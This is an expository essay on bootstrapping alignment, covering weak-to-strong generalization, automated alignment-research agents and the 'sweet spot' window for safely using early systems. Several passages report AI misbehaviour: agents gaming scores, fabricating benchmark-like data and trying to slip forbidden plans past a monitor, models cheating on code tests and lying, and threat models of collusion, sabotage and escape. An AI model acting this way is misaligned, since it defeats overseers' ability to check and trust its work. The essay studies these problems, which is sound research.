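A student model trained to reproduce a weaker teacher's answers can end up with better ones. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains this improvement in terms of misfit, the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. The proof is based on a geometric idea and applies to regression, where the models predict numbers.

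We can treat each possible way of answering the questions as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student's pretraining restricts it to one region of that space. Training then moves it to the point in that region nearest to the teacher.

If the truth is at (0, 0), the student's region is the horizontal axis, and the teacher is at (3, 4), then the teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student ends up at the nearest point on the axis, (3, 0), so its squared error is 9. The improvement of 16 equals the squared distance between the student and the teacher. The student copies the horizontal part of the teacher's error in full but loses the vertical part, which it cannot reproduce.

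A student therefore surpasses its teacher when the teacher's mistakes don't fit the student's way of representing the task. The calculation requires the truth to lie in the student's region and the region to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For real neural networks, the region generally isn't convex. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and relaxes convexity by considering weighted averages of several strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption and still shows that the student gains from disagreeing with its teacher, provided a leftover error term is small. But the student can't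 simply disagree as much as possible, because it has only the teacher's labels to learn from.

This picture also suggests why a chain of models may add little. If M3 can represent everything M2 can, it can copy M2 exactly, including its mistakes, and nothing is gained. Adding a larger model to the chain helps only if it represents the task differently from the model before it.

The results from Burns and colleagues partly fit this theory. Their students did copy the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right will agree with it 70% of the time, so higher agreement is a sign of copying. Without the confidence loss, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Copying also grew worse during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within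 the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tests, but finding that moment requires true labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) identifies the quality of the labels and the quality of the questions as important to this problem.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though a larger network should find it easier to fit anything, including those errors. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models. In their first experiments with artificial mistakes, students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

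A student can outperform its teacher even when it is able to copy the teacher perfectly. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes a simplified mathematical setting in which the student has this ability and the teacher's labels look almost like random guesses. With enough of these labels, the student can still learn the task from the faint signal in them.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a less hopeful result. It shows that, within its framework, a student model trained on a weak model's labels does not converge on the right answer, because the student's own knowledge and the labels are both biased and combining them does not generally remove the bias. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weak models.

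These results agree more than they seem to. Weak labels can help a student model use knowledge it already has, but they cannot correct a mistake that the student shares with its teacher. The worrying mistakes for alignment are of this kind. For example, both models could learn from the same human ratings to prefer work that looks good over work that is good.

### How the set-up differs from people supervising machines

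Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about people who supervise superhuman models.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. If people train such a model on their own judgments, it may learn to predict those judgments, including the mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small language models, and the larger students seemed to be worse at it. So the experiment may understate the danger of imitation, and the favourable trend with size might reverse.

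The other reason is that GPT-4's pretraining data probably included answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. Nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve, so that knowledge may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues partly tested this with image recognition, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The PGR was between about 40% and 60%, so weak supervision can also elicit abilities that nobody demonstrated in the student's pretraining data.

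All these scores measure whether answers are correct. A student model that can identify the response people prefer may still not be inclined to give it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by other researchers in which strong models behaved well on prompts that the weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it did not understand.

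### Using weak supervision more selectively

Research since 2024 has mostly looked for ways to get more out of a weak supervisor than its raw labels.

A straightforward idea is to ignore the supervisor when the student is likely to be right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

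Lang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7% and the ceiling was 93.4%. Ordinary training on weak labels brought the student to 77.9%, the confidence loss to 82.2%, and the selective method to 83.3%, a PGR of 65%. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, the confidence loss left the student at 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, for a PGR of −11%, while the selective method had a PGR of 15%. So a student's confidence is a poor guide without some way to tell when it is justified. Lang and colleagues and their method rely on other datasets with true answers for this, but people would need it most on questions where no true answers are available.

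### Weak models as critics

Someone who cannot write a proof may still notice when one skips a case. Jin and colleagues therefore use the weak model for criticism instead of labels. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it.

On a test of following detailed instructions, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.6% on its own and 72.1% after comments from a model about a quarter of its size. On mathematics competition problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. On hard science questions, the accuracy of the first answer rose only slightly, from 50.5% to 52%, but the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

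It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the critic, because Jin and colleagues did not run the natural comparison, in which the strong model revises its answers without any comments. They did look for comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused those for every attempt. On the science questions, this wiped out the improvement. On the instruction test, the bad comments still raised the score for 16 attempts from 77.8% to 88%, not far below the 90.8% with ordinary comments, so much of that gain probably comes from just having a second try.

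To make the improvement permanent, they train the strong model to give, without comments, the answers it would have given with them. During training, its average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The training uses a comment only if the revised answer is correct, so part of the supervision comes from known correct answers. The method is a promising way to use a critic, but it doesn't yet test what people could do without answers to check against.

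### Passing on a change instead of a policy

Training a student to imitate a weaker teacher can make the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an example using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher's word probabilities serve as feedback at every point. The student initially solved 56.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition, and its smaller teacher solved 51.3%. After distillation, the student solved about 50%.

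The teacher had, however, learned something useful. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had brought it up from 28.5%. Feng and colleagues pass on only this change, by comparing the teacher after reinforcement learning with the same model before it:

reward for a word = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for word A from 10% to 30% and lowered it for word B from 60% to 40%. A student that imitated the teacher would still give B the higher probability. With the new method, A gets a reward of about 1.1 and B a penalty of about 0.4, so the student moves towards A. An additional term keeps the student close to where it started.

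The student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, well above its teacher's, and a stronger student's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer takes only about four hours on eight processors. It can fail when the student writes text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, because comparing the two versions then means little.

The method is attractive for alignment because developers might be able to teach good behaviour to a small model, whose work they can check, and then transfer the change to a large one. But Feng and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

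In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) come a little closer to transferring behaviour. They took a small image classifier that could cope with blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, and trained larger classifiers to arrange pictures internally in a similar way. The larger ones saw only clean pictures, from a harder dataset. A student 25 times the size of its teacher closed 22% of the gap between its earlier score and that of a student trained on corrupted pictures. Pogoncheff and Beyeler count this sort of robustness as aligned behaviour, although it is a long way from trying to do what people want.

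### Several generations in sequence

Few studies run more than one step. The most informative since 2023 is *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which tests a chain of models on chess puzzles. At each step, a small network called the trust function uses the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

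The chain starts with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and ends with one of 14 billion, and each student becomes the next teacher. The numbers are percentages of puzzles solved by students of three sizes, all trained on equally many puzzles:

| How the student was taught | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly by the smallest model, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Through the chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
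| Directly by the smallest model, with filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Through the chain, with filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| From the known solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain adds four points for the largest student with the filter but only one without it, and the filtered chain's advantage over direct teaching grows as the chain progresses. The filtered chain also beats a single filtered step from the 8-billion-parameter model, which gave 46.1%.

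Surprisingly, the filtered chain beats training on the known solutions, mostly because of which puzzles the student sees. For direct teaching, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen but replaced the teacher's moves with the known solutions. The largest student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% with the teacher's moves and about 40% with known solutions to randomly chosen puzzles. The filter favours easier puzzles, but matching their difficulty without using the filter did not help the larger students. The teacher's moves were also sometimes better than the known solutions, according to a chess engine.

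Chess is a favourable place to try this, and Burns and colleagues also found that a chain helped there. Neither group has shown that a chain improves a model's judgment of what people want. Training the filter also requires true labels, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues got from puzzles with known solutions. Each new teacher needs a new filter, because the filter uses the internal activity of one particular teacher.

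A filter trained on labels from one collection of multiple-choice questions worked well on others, but filters became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. In an alignment protocol, a filter trained on work that people can judge would have to remain reliable on work that they cannot.

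## Can AI systems do the research that aligns their successors?

Human researchers invented both the confidence loss and the trust function. In the research form of a step, AI systems look for methods like these. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human help. A few years ago such agents existed only in plans. In 2026 Anthropic had teams of them work on alignment problems, and in one trial a Claude model searched for training data that would align a stronger Claude model.

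### Leike's minimal viable product

Jan Leike argued for this kind of step in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. In his view, humanity can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, and a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may not lie in that part. Rather than bet that it does, he proposed that people build what start-ups call a minimal viable product, the simplest version that is good enough to use. For alignment, this is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. People could then use the system to look for a full solution, if one exists, and Leike did not mind whether the decisive ideas came from people or machines.

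Christiano had asked only that the first machines do some useful work. Leike names the work, which makes it easier to see what the machines need. They have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but not smarter than the best human experts, because they can work much faster and try many things in parallel. Leike asks what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. (Someone has to find the best one, so he needs research to be easier to judge than to produce.)

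The system also doesn't need to be perfectly aligned. An AI that does alignment research doesn't need access to the open internet or the power to act in the world. It can even withhold some of what it knows, as long as it sometimes says something helpful. Leike therefore thought existing techniques might be enough, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings, or recursive reward modelling, in which models help people rate the work of other models.

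Some people doubt that anyone could recognise a good proposal from such a system. Leike answers that if people can't do this even with AI help, they can't recognise good proposals from other people either, and alignment research is stuck whether or not AI systems do it. That is true, but AI systems may produce thousands of proposals, while a human colleague produces a few a year. People also rarely suspect a colleague of trying to mislead them, and whether AI systems would deliberately mislead people is part of what the research has to settle.

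Leike concedes a large drawback, which is that a system built to do alignment research might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Day-to-day alignment experiments look much like other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other. He argues that models will automate machine-learning research anyway once they are good enough, so building an alignment researcher would not change the overall pace.

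### Superalignment and after

In 2023 OpenAI made an automated researcher the goal of its Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Transformer quotes their argument that the techniques of the time relied on people supervising AI, but people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They concluded that the field needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs", which the automated researcher was supposed to help find.

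The team collapsed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*, Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over concerns about the priority it gave to safety. On that account, the dispute was about priorities rather than a failed experiment, so it isn't evidence that the method doesn't work. It does show that a plan to use AI labour for alignment depends on a company remaining willing to use it that way.

In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay of January 2026, Leike, who is now at Anthropic, recalls an old worry that large-scale reinforcement learning might produce agents that pursue unwanted goals and deceive people about them. The first models trained heavily this way gave some grounds for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on tests of its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its successor o3 lied a lot. But Leike has since seen frontier models become more aligned with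 every iteration, and he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, though not yet solved. "We have to actually keep doing the work to get it done," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, and he grants that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in chatbots and other limited assistants is very little evidence about systems that work more independently and are much more capable.

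Even if Leike is right about today's models, and people already have a system they may be able to trust with some research, this mainly helps with the start of the sequence. Whether that system can find out what its successors need depends on the kind of research.

### Which kinds of research can machines do?

Of his three kinds of alignment work, Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI. An agent can design and run an experiment on how two variables are related, and he expects agents to be able to find training methods that raise a benchmark score before long. (Anthropic's agents arguably do this already.)

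Cotton-Barratt counts choosing the benchmark as conceptual research because it means deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, though in practice it is mixed with empirical work and is often the hardest part of that work. Machines are harder to train for conceptual research because no reliable signal shows when someone has made progress. He thinks that if people automated it well, their work would be more or less done, because the machines could then prepare the automation of everything else.

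Models already do some direct alignment work, such as rating other models' answers during training. Developers could also have them audit training data or monitor a system while it trains. This work differs from empirical research as engineering differs from science: the goal is to align a particular system, whether or not anybody learns something general in the process.

Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of empirical research, because it takes nearly the same abilities as research on making AI more capable and so is coming anyway. He thinks it would be more useful to develop better things for the agents to measure before then. He also warns that people may be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring whether a system is aligned. In that case, picking whatever scores highest on their best measure could leave them with a worse system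 than following their best guess about how to train it.

Much of the automation so far has been modest. Given a description and some supervision, current models write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results. Anthropic has also built agents that audit new models. Transformer places this work on the first of four levels described by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At that level, people write the overall procedure and models do many of the tasks within it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that goes further, repairing safety failures in language models with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and susceptibility to one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into helping with something harmful).

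### Nine agents look for a teaching method

A month later, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The researchers chose it partly because a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), measures success. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The agents' main task was to train the strong model to tell which of two chatbot responses people prefer. This is reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

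Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace, and shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Their only guidance on how to proceed was a vague hint, different for each copy, such as to look at the model's internal workings or to reweight the data. They proposed ideas, trained models and sent the models' predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Their workspaces contained no true labels.

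As a human baseline, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 23%. The agents reached 97% after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is not quite even, because at eight hours a day the two researchers would have worked only 112 hours between them, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

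Some of the methods the agents invented are simple. One agent first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them, for a PGR of 68%. Another reached 75% by keeping only the half whose labels best fitted the way the strong model arranged the examples, so that similar examples mostly had the same label. This second method resembles the theory that a student gains where the teacher's mistakes don't fit the student's representation of the task. Many of the directions that succeeded were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

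Without the hints, the agents soon crowded into a few ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their result was still almost three times the human one. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human still played in this research. That seems too strong, because people also picked the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and caught the agents cheating.

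Agents found many ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without the weak teacher. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program on some tests and read off the result. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries. They had kept both tasks out of the main search because of these workarounds.

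A method found on two small models is useful for a bootstrapping step only if it also works on the successor. The best method did well on new tasks with models of the same size, with a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The coding result was about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse on code.

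Then Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The method uses the untrained model's preferences to correct the weak labels, and on this data those preferences were not clear enough. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting them was too simple. Anthropic also concludes more generally that agents exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work on, and suggests letting them test on several datasets during the search.

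### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train small open models to behave better, one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, following instructions hidden in a document, and revealing private information. An earlier version had "reliably mitigate" in its title. The later title is fairer, since each of these failures has several public benchmarks.

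For each failure, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a short guide to each method they found.
2. Five other agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each picked a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, so that it could not make up a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and a second monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
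4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored it, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 4 for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. The score for each benchmark resembles the PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling:

gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

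The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number across three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. The ordinary average is about 28%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 40 × 5, or 20%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving some benchmarks and neglecting others.

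This worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also passed three tests that the agents had not optimised for. For every failure, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better on almost every test with Petri, an automated audit in which a model invents new scenarios to provoke the failure and scores the worst behaviour it sees.

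Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there but only 2% on a second benchmark, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third. In a similar trial with jailbreaks, almost none of the improvement carried over.

Better scores did not always mean better behaviour either. On Petri's deception scale, which runs from 1 to 10 with lower being safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method only to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off. The trained models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check on general ability used so few test questions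 that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass.

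On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, whereas the 20% averages the proposals of six people, good and bad. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%. Those two methods are similar, since both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. For example, a small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but say something else when a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer. The agent's method also adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to contradict false statements rather than everything a user says.

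The contest is not like for like, mainly because the people submitted an idea once, without trying it, while the agents could see their scores and improve. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. The geometric mean is also hard on first drafts, because a single benchmark that fails to improve reduces the whole score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues say that they don't regard this as a direct comparison, and that people at leading developers might have had stronger ideas. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. Their conclusion is easy to believe, since an agent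 costs $4 an hour and a person costs $150.

In the August study, thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty that did not. In the April study, different starting points had helped a great deal. Human ideas may have made little difference in August because all the agents had read the survey of the literature, and so already had plenty of starting points.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer (a few attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating caught by the monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8 that relied partly on reading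 the agents' reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model's plans to cheat still tend to show up in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and that one that tried harder might succeed.

### Sonnet 5 works on Opus 4.8

In most of this work, Claude was improving models far weaker than itself. In a bootstrapping protocol, a weaker model has to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this once, having Claude Sonnet 5 correct a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus model 158. The checkpoint had received its initial supervised training, including some data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

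Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. For instance, training a model to be consistent can entrench bad tendencies it already has. To keep the attempts quick and cheap, the researchers let Sonnet create training data but not change the training method. They scored the results with Petri and rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

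Chen and colleagues applied the same check on refusals in two week-long runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and it ruled out the highest-scoring versions. The best version of the smaller model that passed the check scored 21.6 on their combined measure. Another version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, as did nearly all the rejected versions.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, reaches 72%. So Sonnet got about nine-tenths of the way to the company's own result, with some 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. For comparison, the developers of the open models Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat used roughly 300,000 and more than 1.4 million human or machine preferences.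 (Anthropic calls Sonnet's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but the paper sticks to the comparison with open models.)

This is the nearest anyone has come to a real step in the research form, and it went well, though the test favoured Sonnet in some ways. In the experiments on small models, Petri was the final test, and nobody had used it to choose a method. Here Sonnet was trying to improve the Petri score, and the paper reports no result on a second test that Sonnet had not worked towards. Given what happened to the teams with a single benchmark, that is a real gap, although an audit that covers ten failures and makes up its own scenarios is harder to overfit. Anthropic's production training also has to address many problems beyond these ten, such as political bias. The researchers did not check whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement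 learning on other tasks, which a developer may still want to run on an early checkpoint.

Sonnet also did only a narrow part of the research. People had chosen the failures, the audit, the reasons for rejection and the training method, which covers nearly all the work that Cotton-Barratt would call conceptual. Not letting Sonnet change the training method may have limited its results considerably. In an experiment on sycophancy in a two-billion-parameter model, agents that could vary only the data closed at most 6% of the gap, while agents that could also change the training objective and everything else closed 26%. The experiment covered only one failure in a small model, and the larger Opus model evidently responds better to data alone. But the result suggests that agents with more freedom could do better than Sonnet did, and would leave people with more to check.

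A two-point difference on an index is also a small gap in capability. Chen and colleagues stopped after one step and did not use the improved Opus to align the next model.

They describe two problems that could arise in a longer sequence. First, a new failure may have no benchmark, either because weaker models never showed it or because it was too rare to bother with, so the agents would have no score to improve. One of their suggestions is to train a model on the history of earlier generations to predict the next generation's failures from what people know about the current one. Second, experiments may get slower. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may only appear when a system works on its own for days. Alignment would then still improve, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

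### A problem of unknown difficulty

Some critics think they can reject bootstrapping without knowing these details. They argue that a company that plans to have AI solve alignment has admitted that it can't solve the problem itself. It doesn't know how hard the problem is, and it plans to use an untried method with systems that don't exist yet, expecting a disaster if the method fails. In the critics' view, people who know so little about a problem usually underestimate it. They say nobody would accept such a plan for a bridge, let alone for something on which everyone's survival may depend. They compare it to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets before the invention of metalworking, and being reassured by a switch from maple to oak.

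In his argument for a minimal viable product, Leike agrees that people don't know how hard alignment is but draws the opposite conclusion. If people can solve alignment on their own, AI help will get them there sooner, and if they can't, they will need the help. The unknown difficulty is at least as strong an objection to a plan that doesn't use AI.

But this only shows that research with AI help is better than research without it. The critics object mainly to companies continuing to build more capable systems in the meantime, relying on a solution they expect to have later. Someone could fully agree with Leike about the value of automated researchers and still want developers to wait until those researchers have found a solution.

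Defenders of the plan can reply that waiting is not an option. If one company stops, another will build the same systems with worse methods, so a risky plan carried out carefully is the best available. The critics take this argument more seriously, but they object that companies leave it out of their published plans. Including it would mean admitting that the plan could kill everyone and that they would prefer a coordinated halt. Their silence makes a halt less likely, which then makes it true that waiting is not an option. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also thinks that much depends on effort. Transformer reports his estimate that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Clark wrote in Import AI in June 2026 that "we're rolling very scary dice" unless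 better alignment techniques come before AI systems improve themselves without people.

The experiments of 2026 weaken one part of the objection, because AI systems can now provide some of the help with alignment research and are good at reducing failures that people can already measure. The comparison to wooden rockets is less apt than it was in 2022. It is still unknown how hard the rest of the problem is, and more success on benchmarks won't settle that.

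*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, separates three ways the plan could fail. A system that secretly works against its developers could sabotage the research. People and machines might together find no way to align the next system, and know that they hadn't. Or they might wrongly believe they had found one. Nobody knows how hard the problem is. If it is hard, the second outcome becomes more likely, and so does the third, because there are more chances to go wrong without noticing. The second is the least dangerous of the three, provided that the company then stops.

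Cotton-Barratt sets a more modest goal for automated empirical and direct work than solving alignment. It has to keep systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe until AI can also help with the conceptual research. Until then, he warns, developers may be relying on luck for existing techniques to carry over to each new generation of AI.

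## How good must the first system be?

Anthropic could have Sonnet 5 work on a stronger model because it already had a Sonnet model it was willing to use for the job. At the start of a sequence, nobody has such a system, so people have to make the first one with whatever weak alignment solution they can find. That system must be capable enough to add something to what people could have done alone, but not so capable that the weak solution might fail and leave them with a system that can do serious damage.

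### The window

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls the range between these limits the "sweet spot". Systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve how people deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to apply their abilities to it. These systems also have no realistic option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

That upper limit depends on a system's capabilities, not its motives. This partly answers an old objection to bootstrapping. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who argue that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. Inside the window, people can be fairly safe without full alignment, since a system with bad motives could not take over. Using the system effectively is harder, because it can still hand in bad research, and good security won't make it put more effort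 into the work.

Whether the window exists depends on which abilities AI systems develop first, and people can move both edges. Better computer security, monitoring for AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, and defences against attacks such as engineered diseases all raise the upper edge. AI systems can help with all three.

The lower edge of the window depends on what the first step requires. A system that runs experiments designed by people becomes useful much earlier than one that has to supply the ideas. Some researchers think limited systems can greatly speed up the safety research people already do, and that this research would help a lot. Others call it a wild guess that such research is a large part of what alignment needs. If it isn't, the lower edge is much higher and may lie above the upper one, leaving no window.

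Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously. He also considers that the window might be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, or that systems in it might have the right abilities but people can't get useful work out of them. He calls the range above the window the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. He expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to enter this zone. Developers should use their time in the window to learn enough about shaping AI systems' motives to enter it safely.

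Carlsmith's diagrams show capability as a single line, which he admits is a simplification. Real systems are better at some things than at others. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes using this unevenness to build systems that are strong in the abilities people need and weak in those that would make them dangerous in combination. An AI that does alignment research doesn't need to be persuasive or know how to make a virus. But it does need to be good at programming, which requires many of the same skills as hacking.

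### Three weak solutions

In the Arbital document on the steering problem, Christiano lists several methods that might be good enough for a first stage, though he doubts they would work for the last.

One approach is to use agents that work only for reward, and to check on them. Overseers can audit at random, automate the audits and audit the auditors. They can also split a system into parts with different values and little freedom, or use agents that care only about the near future or are extremely averse to risk. People already get useful work from employees who work for the money, and this approach doesn't require anyone to write down what they ultimately want.

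Penalties deter faking only if auditors can recognise at least some fakes. Suppose an agent can save effort worth half a point by faking a piece of work, and the overseer audits one piece in 20. If auditors recognise every fake, a penalty of more than 10 points makes faking unprofitable, because 5% of 10 is 0.5. If they recognise only one fake in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 points. If the work is too advanced for them to recognise any, no penalty is high enough. Penalties also wouldn't deter an agent that could take control of the points.

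Agents with different values could watch each other, but they might collude. Christiano suggests giving them opposed interests or having other agents report signs of collusion, but he still considers collusion a serious obstacle. In a first stage, however, people can choose work they can check and give the agent few opportunities to tamper with its reward.

How well this works now depends heavily on the model. The company Gray Swan tested how often models get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

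Christiano's next candidate is a narrow tool that answers questions, proposes plans or carries out one limited task. It may be easier to build because it has no goals to get right. Researchers have already studied programs that search for good solutions by repeatedly consulting a decision-maker, who never has to write down a complete set of preferences.

Such tools need a person to make every substantial decision, including many that are easy to overlook. Before a team produces a plan, it has to decide which facts to look up, which experts to ask, which questions to take first and how much computing time to give each one. If a person has to approve all of these decisions, the tool becomes less useful than a black box that outputs good plans. This is tolerable for a first stage, because a few researchers using a few tools can make the decisions themselves.

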